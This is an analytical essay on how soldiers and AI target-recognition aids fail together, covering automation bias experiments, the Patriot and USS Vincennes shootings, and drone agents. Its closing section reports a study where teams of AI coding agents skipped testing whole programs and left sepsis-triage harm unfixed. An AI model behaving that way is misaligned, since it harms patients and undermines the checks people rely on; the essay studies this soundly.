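The threshold is 90% if killing a resident is nine times as bad as sparing a gunman, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Harm has no natural unit, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms.

The table applies the rule to two situations, using the earlier recogniser, which marks 95% of armed enemies and 5% of everyone else. The crowded street has the same share of enemies as the busy town, and a stray shot there could also hit someone else. In the ambush, someone has just fired from the window and the squad is in the open, so sparing the gunman could get a soldier killed within seconds.

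| | Crowded street | Ambush |
|---|---|---|
| C(F) compared with C(M) | 19 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Threshold for shooting | 95% | 50% |
| Probability of an enemy before the AI's output | 2% | 80% |
| Probability with a box | 28% | 99% |
| Probability without a box | 0.1% | 17% |

In the crowded street, the leader should hold fire with or without a box, though a box is a good reason to take cover and look again. In the ambush, the leader has enough reason to fire before the AI produces anything, so a box doesn't change the decision. The absence of a box could, because 17% is well below the threshold. Perhaps the gunman has left and a resident has come to the window.

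But the 17% assumes that the recogniser still finds 95% of enemies during an ambush. If smoke and a curtain cut this to 50%, the probability without a box would be 68%, and the rule would favour firing. The leader in the ambush therefore needs to know how often the AI misses people in smoke, while the leader in the crowded street needs to know how often it marks residents.

The AI matters most when the leader is unsure. If the leader sees a 50% chance of an enemy and the threshold is 90%, a box raises the probability to 95% and its absence lowers it to 5%, so the decision depends entirely on the software. An army would most like to have the AI in these cases, but they are also where an error does the most harm.

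This arithmetic is useful in planning, when commanders write rules for opening fire and developers decide how readily the software should draw a box, but nobody does it in two seconds. The rule leaves out the option of waiting behind a wall, which is often better than either shooting or ignoring the figure. It also isn't a legal test, since a soldier can't make an unlawful shot lawful by giving little weight to a resident's life.

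People seem to adjust their standard of evidence without being taught the formula. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, a study for Canada's defence research agency, Bryant and Smith (2009) gave some targets features that didn't clearly mark them as friend or enemy. Participants apparently lowered their standard for calling someone an enemy a little when enemy soldiers had these features, but raised it considerably when friendly soldiers had them. This is sensible if shooting a friend is a much worse mistake than failing to shoot an enemy.

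### Aids that can only confirm a friend

The threshold is particularly hard to apply when the AI or another aid has no way to identify an enemy. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied such an aid in simulated combat. A device on the rifle sends a signal to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Without a reply, the aid can only return "unknown", which covers enemies, civilians and friends whose transponders have failed.

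The chance that an "unknown" is hostile depends on who is in the area. Suppose a squad meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, and 1 in 10 friendly transponders is broken. The aid returns "unknown" for the 5 friends with broken transponders and all 50 enemies, so 91% of the unknowns are hostile. In a town with 50 friends, 10 enemies and 40 residents, it also returns "unknown" for 55 people, but only 18% of them are hostile.

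The researchers told some participants how reliable the aid was and left others to find out for themselves. They used response bias, a person's general readiness to call a target hostile, as a sign of reliance on the aid. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, participants who weren't told the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it less than those who were. This suggests that hiding an aid's error rate doesn't reliably make people cautious when they should be, and may just make them use it less.

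Telling soldiers the error rate is a simple remedy, but it is easier in a laboratory than on patrol, because an experimenter chooses the mix of targets and so can give a true figure for "unknown". In the example above, a squad that learned the figure of 91% in the first fight would be badly wrong if it relied on that figure in the town.

Hollands later worked on an aid that detects targets automatically. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, researchers told each soldier how reliable the system was, usually between 50% and 100%, and how likely it was to pick out a soldier rather than a civilian. Hollands said that people detected targets much better with the aid, whatever its bias. Participants who knew its bias were also more likely to show the same bias. It isn't obvious that this is good calibration, because a soldier who knows that an aid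 marks too many civilians should perhaps discount its marks instead of marking more civilians too.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a test with live ammunition. Twelve American military police wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the size of this effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, though with only 12 soldiers a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. But the result fits the design of such aids, which give information about friends and very little about enemies.

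The word the display uses for an unidentified person may matter too. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) describes a study in which roughly a quarter of American participants backed an attack when they knew a civilian would die. The share rose to 53% when the victim was an "unidentified" bystander. Support was lower in Britain. The participants were members of the public answering questions about bombing, so the percentages don't carry over to trained soldiers with rifles. But the study is a good reason to test whether soldiers read "unknown" as "probably hostile". "No reply" would describe the aid's result more accurately.

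### Cues that draw attention away from other dangers

A box that correctly marks a window can also cause harm if the leader looks there and misses a gunman in the doorway. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this for the US Army in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Their 16 participants, eight Army personnel and eight civilians, each sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that imitated a helmet display.

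The participants searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on the display pointed to every tank and to half of the mines, but never to the soldiers. In 10% of trials, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. It never had an arrow, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did, and the participants had instructions to report it before anything else.

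Participants found mines marked with an arrow much faster than unmarked mines. But they noticed the nuclear device in only 53% of trials when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier. The arrow therefore seems to have made them miss about a quarter of the devices they would otherwise have found, even though they knew that the device mattered more than the tank.

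The design may exaggerate the effect because each trial ended once the participant had reported an object. Someone who found the tank first had no chance to notice the device a second later, whereas a squad leader could keep looking. But the participants were in no danger, and a leader under fire might look around less.

Yeh and Wickens then tested cues that could be wrong. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and looked for camouflaged targets with cues that were either always right or right 75% of the time. Yeh's *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000) reports that people noticed more of the unexpected, unmarked targets when the cues were only partly reliable, apparently because perfect cues gave them less reason to look elsewhere.

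Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, studied what happens when the cue is wrong. They asked 56 people to find a particular object among 48 similar ones in a room. Participants searched without help or with one of three aids in a headset: an arrow pointing at the object, a small map showing its location, or a picture of it. The aid was always right for half of the participants and wrong 17% of the time for the other half.

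The arrow saved about 10 seconds per search. People who used it were right 89% of the time when it was correct and 13% when it was wrong, compared with about 65% without any aid. With the picture, accuracy fell less, from 80% when it was correct to 43% when it was wrong, probably because people had to compare the picture with each object and so kept checking for themselves. The trials with a wrong cue were also harder because the right answer was that the object wasn't there.

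Some participants caught the arrow's mistakes, but they took 41 seconds on average, which is more time than a squad leader has. Those who followed the arrow took 11 seconds. The arrow was still right often enough to raise average accuracy above the unaided level, but the design that helped most when it was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Yeh, in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped more than a handheld display when it was correct, and did more harm when it marked something that wasn't a target.

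A red box around a figure is at least as compelling as an arrow. A less prominent marker, such as a tick at the edge of the view, might cause fewer of these errors but would take longer to use.

### The West Point experiment

Future officers might handle such advice better than the public, or they might handle it worse because they are so used to following procedures. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public on the same task. The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, it included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

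Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds in which they learned whether each answer was right. They then completed five easier rounds and five harder ones, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

After giving an answer, participants received advice in about eight of every nine rounds and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said the adviser either had gone through extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

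The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
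| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The second row is the fairest measure of automation bias because it covers only the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. It adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

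They did so while trusting AI about as much as the public did. A person's trust score did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice, so an army that surveyed only its soldiers' trust would have missed the difference in behaviour. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, more worried about its dangers, and much less inclined to think it is more accurate than people.

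The 44% and 45% figures for algorithm aversion probably include many people who rejected nothing, which weakens Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about four rounds out of nine, so there should have been around 524 easier rounds with advice. The table counts 516, which is nearly all of them, including those in which a cadet gave the right answer and the AI agreed. The cadet then had no reason to switch, yet not switching seems to count as aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore gives good evidence on automation bias but very little on how common aversion is.

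The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched in about 11% to 12% of rounds either way. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and it is reasonable to listen more to a tested system if that is all one knows about it. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so the result also shows that an undeserved label could make officers rely on a bad system.

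It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may have helped, but they say that they can't prove it. The groups differed in several other ways:

- The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which many people had started using AI.
- 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.
- The cadets were much better at the task. In practice, the public did barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

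The statistical adjustment accounts for sex and practice scores, but not for the difference in dates. It can't fully correct for comparing volunteers from one American academy with people from nine countries.

The bigger limits concern how well the results apply to combat. The experiment was an online survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for it. They weren't tired or in danger, and their mistakes put no one at risk. They were also cadets rather than sergeants with ten years in the infantry. The experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they overlook an aircraft because the AI fails to mention it.

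Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. The squad leader's goggles draw a red box as soon as the figure appears, before the leader can form a separate opinion. The 8.3% is therefore probably a better estimate of how cadets treat a second opinion than of how infantry would treat the box in the goggles.

### Whether confidence displays, explanations and training help

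A display could show how sure the AI is, so that soldiers rely on it more when it is more likely to be right. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tried this in virtual reality with 36 active-duty American soldiers, 29 of whom produced usable results. A figure in uniform walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

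The figure always had a box around it. In some rounds the box came with an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown as a bar or as the number of filled dots in a row of ten. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. Gardony and colleagues expected it to improve the soldiers' decisions and the dots to work best, since people often understand "8 out of 10" more easily than "80%".

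There was little evidence that either version changed the overall error rate. But when soldiers called a distant figure with a clear camouflage pattern an enemy, the estimate may have made them wrong more often. They were wrong about 18% of the time with only the box and about 33% of the time with the dots. The bar also seemed to raise this error rate. The ranges of uncertainty are wide and overlap, so the increase with the dots may be smaller than it looks.

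Gardony and colleagues suggest that soldiers are normally cautious about calling someone an enemy, but gave up some of this caution when they couldn't see well and had an estimate to lean on. The estimate was also least accurate when the figure was far away, so this reliance was less sensible than it sounds. Distance, darkness and smoke often impair both a soldier's vision and a camera's image, so the soldier may rely on the AI most when it is least reliable, even if the display accurately shows its uncertainty. A display that showed nothing until the estimate reached a minimum quality might work better, though soldiers could then misinterpret the absence of an estimate.

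Explanations have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the AI's output and check it independently. Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "threat, based on 14 features" would be useless to the squad leader. Highlighting the long object that led the software to draw the box might help, because the leader can look at it and see a broom. It would help less if the leader couldn't make out the object either.

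Asking the leader to judge the window before showing the box, as the West Point experiment did, would follow the same advice. This takes time, so it suits a planned shot or a drone operator watching a house better than a sudden movement in a window.

The evidence for training is promising but mostly indirect. The West Point cadets did better than the public, and participants who knew an aid's reliability relied on it more. But a little training could backfire. In a nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. A one-hour introduction that mainly shows soldiers how impressive the goggles are might be worse than no training. However, in the comparison of cadets with the public, knowledge and experience of AI didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice,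 so it is unclear how much this pattern matters for cadets.

The most useful training is probably practice in which soldiers find out afterwards whether the box was right. They rarely learn this on patrol. A soldier who shoots at a wrong box may discover the mistake, but one who ignores a correct box may never know that there was a gunman. Experience alone could therefore give soldiers a distorted idea of how good the system is, however long they use it.

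### Whether better AI makes errors harder to catch

Some of these findings suggest that a more accurate system could be more dangerous because its users stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Warden and colleagues also say that people become more likely to miss a system's failures as it becomes more reliable, although they cite one study that suggests the opposite. Yeh's finding that partly reliable cues left people more alert to unmarked targets fits the same pattern.

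This is a good objection to relying on the soldier as a safety check, but it doesn't follow that soldiers would be better off with worse AI. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the soldier catches half of its errors, leaving uncaught errors in 5% of cases. If developers cut the AI's error rate to 1% and the soldier stops checking altogether, that falls to 1%. Uncaught errors would increase only if the soldier had been catching more than nine in ten before, which few people under fire are likely to do.

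The calculation is less reassuring when conditions change. The same system might be wrong 1% of the time where its developers tested it and 30% of the time in a new town with different clothes and weather. A soldier who has stopped checking would then act on every error, while one who still caught half of them would act on wrong results 15% of the time. Habits formed over months of nearly perfect results won't disappear on arrival in the new town, and the software's confidence scores may be just as high as before.

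So an army should take the more accurate system, but it shouldn't count on soldiers to catch the remaining errors. It also needs a way to keep them checking when errors are rare. The boxes should stay as accurate as possible in combat, but instructors can plant wrong ones in exercises so that soldiers see the system's rare errors before they have to catch one in combat.

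## How a soldier and an AI fail together

Suppose developers design the software to draw a red box around anyone holding a long object, and instructors teach the squad leader that a red box means a threat. A resident at a window picks up a broom, the box appears, and the leader fires. The resident dies even though the software worked as designed and the leader followed the training.

A joint failure is a bad outcome caused by how the soldier and the system interact. It can happen when each performs within its specification, so testing them separately may not reveal it. In a plain machine fault, such as a cracked sensor that produces false boxes, replacing the sensor solves the problem. In a plain human error, the display is correct and clear but the soldier fires at the wrong window. In the broom case, neither a headset that worked better nor a more alert leader would have helped, because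 the developers and the instructors gave the box different meanings. Most real accidents probably mix all three.

### What a human check is worth

Having a human make the final decision is a common answer to worries about AI errors, and how much safety it adds depends on what the human does. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the soldier independently catches 80% of its errors, 1% of cases remain wrong. If the soldier accepts the AI's output unchecked nine times in ten, and catches 80% of the errors in the rest, 4.6% remain wrong, though an organisation chart would show the same human check in both cases.

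The general formula is

errors remaining = e × (1 − v × k)

where e is the AI's error rate, v is the share of outputs that the soldier really checks, and k is the share of errors that a real check catches. The table applies this to 1,000 outputs and adds some complications. All the figures are invented.

| What the soldier does | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 |
| Checks everything and catches 80% of errors | 10 |
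| Accepts nine in ten and checks the rest | 46 |
| Has time to check only half | 30 |
| Checks everything, but catches only 20% of errors in poor light, where the AI makes four-fifths of its errors | 34 |
| Checks everything and catches 80% of errors, but also rejects 5% of correct outputs | 58 |

In the row on poor light, the soldier's errors are not independent of the AI's. A trial in daylight might correctly show that soldiers catch 80% of the AI's errors. But if dusk confuses both the camera and the soldier, soldiers will catch a smaller share of the errors just when the AI makes more of them. The soldier's check is more useful when the soldier knows something the camera can't show, such as that a neighbouring squad is due to enter the building.

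Time also limits checking. If a proper check takes ten seconds and a new box appears every five, even a conscientious leader can check only half of them. The squad leader at the window has a second or two, barely enough to look at the box, let alone look for evidence against it.

In the last row, the human check raises the number of wrong decisions from the 50 the AI would make alone to 58. This soldier is good at catching errors, but the AI is right so often that rejecting a small share of its correct outputs adds more errors than the catches remove. But some wrong decisions do more harm than others. The check may still be worth having if most of the soldier's mistakes are holding fire when a gunman is there and most of the catches save residents.

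Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, discuss a similar problem in terms of meaningful human control. One of the idea's two basic premises is that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not an acceptable level of control. The soldier who accepts nine outputs in ten is close to pressing the button in this way.

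### Whether the pair does better than either alone

The best general evidence on how people and AI perform together comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

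People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options. The choice at the window is closer to those tasks than to writing a text or making a picture.

The result also depended heavily on which partner was stronger. The combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task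 are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. This sounds right, and it means that a soldier is a poor safeguard on the tasks where the army most needs the AI.

For an army deciding whether to buy the headset, the relevant comparison is with soldiers alone, and that result is encouraging. If the army presents the soldier as a safeguard against the AI's errors, the comparison with whichever of the two performs better alone also matters. Neither result transfers directly to combat, because the participants included doctors, students and online workers, and results varied widely between experiments. An average score may also give a needless delay the same weight as a resident's death.

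Most of the experiments predate modern language models, but newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the pattern yet. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some figures may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

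In the newer analysis, results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a task. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The new finding is only an association, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. In a squad, the AI could watch eight windows for movement while the leader judges who is there. If the AI instead labels a figure "enemy" and the leader has to confirm the label, both are doing the same job, and the leader is doing it second and in a hurry.

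### Wrong boxes and missing boxes

No public record shows how often infantry and AI fail together, so the squad examples that follow are hypothetical. The most obvious joint failure is acting on a false cue. A squad is crossing a street at dusk when the AI draws a box around a shape in a doorway. The leader looks, sees a man holding something dark, and takes it for a rifle. Without the box, the leader might have seen a man with an umbrella. The leader did check, but the box had already influenced what the leader expected to see. In the formula, v was 1 but k was close to zero.

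A soldier can also miss a danger because the display did not mark it. The squad enters a courtyard, and the headsets mark two people at the far end but miss a gunman lying under a blanket in a shed on the left. Before the squad had headsets, the soldier covering the left side would have looked inside the shed, but now that soldier sees no marker on it and turns to help with the two people.

Suppose a soldier alone spots 80% of hidden gunmen and the AI marks 90%. If the two search independently, together they miss only 2%. If the soldier looks only where the AI has drawn a marker, they miss at least 10%. Because the soldier alone would miss 20%, a trial could correctly find that the headset halves the number of missed gunmen. Readers could easily overlook that independent searching would have cut that number to a tenth.

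Kahn and colleagues call the mistake in the doorway an error of commission and the one at the shed an error of omission. They cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Errors of omission may therefore get less attention than they deserve.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at attacking aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. According to The Register (2004), they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three people died, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. One aircraft had been classified as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

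The Board found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design and training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when crews would have no time to examine each target. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, which the Board described as 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

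Patriot looks very safe or very dangerous depending on which of those numbers is used. It shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of its engagements hit friendly forces, which fits two aircraft out of eleven engagements. A crew member judging whether a particular shot was right needed the 18% figure, which nobody could have known at the time. The same problem arises in the busy town, where the recogniser is right about most residents but wrong about most of the people it marks with a box.

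The crews also had little to check the software against. The electronic system that should have identified friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. Links to other radars were weak too, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to the British account quoted in The Register, the Tornado's own identification equipment had also failed, and the American crew was inexperienced and lacked useful equipment. The shootings therefore involved machine faults, but they were joint failures because the crews' training and the automatic procedure left so little chance of catching those faults.

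The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system and sharing more information between radars. More control alone would probably have achieved little, because an operator who sees only the system's wrong classification has no reason to reject it.

The case is a good warning against training infantry to trust a system in one kind of fight and then sending them into another. It is weaker evidence about how a squad leader would treat a red box, because Patriot crews judged distant aircraft from a console, while the leader can usually see part of the window. The Board also cautions that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report is classified.

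### Modes, old markers and lost skills

A mode is a setting that changes what a system does, and a soldier who is mistaken about the mode can misread a display even when every marker is accurate. Suppose the leader sets the headsets to mark only people with visible weapons, because the squad is crossing a crowded market and boxes around everyone would be useless. An hour later the squad reaches a farmhouse with the setting unchanged. One soldier remembers from training that the headset marks every person, sees no boxes, and reports the yard as empty. Someone without a visible weapon is standing behind a tractor. The report is wrong even though the software followed its setting and the soldier was right that there were no boxes.

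Automatic changes could make this worse. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a mathematical model that raises the AI's authority as trust grows and lowers it when conditions become uncertain. In a simulation of strike planning, trust collapsed too fast for the oversight mechanism to reduce the AI's authority gradually, so the model withdrew it abruptly. The result comes from equations and starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose, and no people took part. Still, it is reasonable to worry that if a headset reduces its role when smoke fills the street, the soldier will get more work at the worst moment and may not notice the change.

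An outdated marker can mislead the squad in a similar way. Suppose a neighbouring team occupies a house on the right, and its green marker appears on everyone's map. The team's radio fails just before they leave by the back door, so the marker stays on the house. The map correctly shows the last position it received, but the squad leader reads it as the team's current position and has every rifle cover the buildings on the left. Three minutes later, an enemy enters the empty house on the unprotected side.

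People made mistakes like this long before they had AI. Madison and colleagues describe how an American A-10 aircraft attacked a unit of Marines during the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq. They blame breakdowns in communication and a reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings, which left the forces without a common understanding of the battle. A shared map might well have helped, but it might also have made the pilot confident in an outdated picture of where the Marines were.

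Loss of skill can stay hidden for months because it shows only when the system drops out. A squad might follow arrows on its displays through every exercise. If jamming removes the arrows on the night of an attack, the leader has to use a paper map for the first time since basic training, and the squad may turn one street too early and walk towards another unit's line of fire. Even if the display works 99% of the time, its failures will tend to come when the squad most needs to know where it is, because an enemy has every reason to start jamming just before a fight.

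According to an Army briefing after the Patriot shootings, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the operators' skills had "atrophied", including some needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft. The briefing attributed this to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, not to the automation. The case shows that soldiers lose skills they don't practise, but not that a headset will cause this. An army could probably avoid much of the problem by switching the headsets off in some exercises, as long as commanders accept that squads will look less capable during them.

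### One sighting on nine screens

A shared display can make one error look like agreement. The leader's headset wrongly marks the figure in the window as a threat and sends the marker to all nine soldiers. One of them reports over the radio, "I have him too," meaning that the marker is on the display. Another says the same. The leader now seems to have three witnesses, and each of the two soldiers has heard the other confirm the threat. Only the leader's headset has detected anything, although nobody has lied or broken a rule.

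In the busy town, three independent alarms from the earlier recogniser would put the probability that the figure is an enemy at over 99%. One alarm shown on three screens puts it at 28%. A leader who mistakes the single alarm for three independent ones would be almost certain that the person is an enemy, when they are more likely to be a resident.

Three headsets that each detect the figure with their own cameras are better evidence, but their detections aren't independent, because they run the same software, which may mistake the same coat for a person from every angle. A soldier who looks at the window without the display would provide a more independent check. The marker could also show its source, for example "one camera, shared with eight", so that soldiers don't mistake "I have him too" for a new sighting. Squads could, at no cost, use different words for seeing a person and seeing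 a marker.

### USS Vincennes

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes reached a false agreement of this kind without a shared red box. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and displays, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing.

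The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the mistake from the ship's data tapes. It began when an operator checked the aircraft's identification signal. The equipment received signals from a particular area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. For almost 90 seconds, that area stayed on the airport the airliner had just left, which military aircraft also used. The equipment picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14, although Aegis never linked that code to the airliner.

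Several people heard the announcement and accepted it. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment, but the F-14 label stayed. Shortly before the captain fired, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. Three others supported this, though the inquiry couldn't establish that they had reached the conclusion independently.

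The console in front of the officer advising the captain on air threats showed the correct altitude, but the officer didn't check it. That officer told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was occupied with the gunboats and, by one senior commander's estimate, had less than a minute to make the final decision. The captain's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time.

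People under stress can unconsciously fit new information to what they already expect, which military psychologists and doctors sometimes call scenario fulfilment. The inquiry thought this a likely explanation for the altitude reports. It is hard to prove from interviews afterwards, but few other explanations fit an operator repeatedly reporting that the aircraft was descending while the console showed it climbing. The inquiry also suggested that the operator might have confused distance with altitude, a simpler mistake that could have happened under the same stress.

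Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The general in charge of US forces in the region thought the last report might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings. The investigating admiral concluded that the captain might not have fired if all his information had come from Aegis.

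The case is only a loose example of algorithm aversion, though Kahn and colleagues use it as one. They say the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner, but the inquiry doesn't support this. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgment. The crew did override correct information from the system, but mostly by listening to each other instead of reading it.

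The Vincennes case is still relevant to a squad. If a soldier shouts "rifle!", the squad leader could easily believe the shout over a correct display, and three more soldiers might repeat it within a second. The leader also has even less time than the Vincennes captain had. But the Vincennes crew worked in an enclosed control room with specialised jobs, and no software recommended a target to them, so the case can't show how often infantry would ignore a correct marker.

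More attention to the system's data might have prevented the shooting on the Vincennes, while the Patriot crews needed more reason and more means to doubt their system. Telling all soldiers to trust machines more, or less, in response to either case would make the other kind of accident more likely.

### When an agent directs the drones

Joint failures are harder to trace when the soldier gives an order to an AI agent that directs several drones, as in Rivet's proposal. Suppose the squad leader asks the agent to find out whether anyone in the upstairs room is armed. The agent sends one drone to find the room and another to examine whoever is inside. The first drone picks a similar window in the building next door. The second correctly detects a person with a long object in that window. The agent combines the two reports and tells the leader that someone in the upstairs room is armed.

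The second drone's report was accurate, and the agent combined what it received. Only the choice of window was wrong, but no part of the system was meant to check that window against the leader's original order. If four steps in such a chain each go right 97% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four go right about 89% of the time. The leader sees only the last sentence, so a human check at the end is unlikely to catch an early mistake.

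Experiments on teams of AI agents suggest that joint failure involves more than small errors multiplying. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents running the same model, all on non-military tasks. In one task, the agents wrote software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In another they built a program to recommend news articles, and in the rest they wrote consulting proposals.

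The sepsis task included two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was only about 1 and 5 points. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

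Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to fix the harm when they did discover it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The evidence was weaker on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model. A separate AI model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, so some of the labels may be wrong.

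Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work didn't reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole result, with the power to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement also included a written safety document from the manager. It usually brought the team back to about the safety level of a single agent, which can still be unsafe.

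A drone over a street may not have time to check its work again, as agents writing software do by rerunning it. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. The mechanism could still plausibly appear in the window example, where one drone was responsible for finding the room and another for examining the person, but neither was responsible for checking that the answer matched the question. A designated safety agent would need the leader's original words, the drones' video and the authority to stop the whole operation. It might still repeat the drones' mistake about a broom if it ran the same recognition model.

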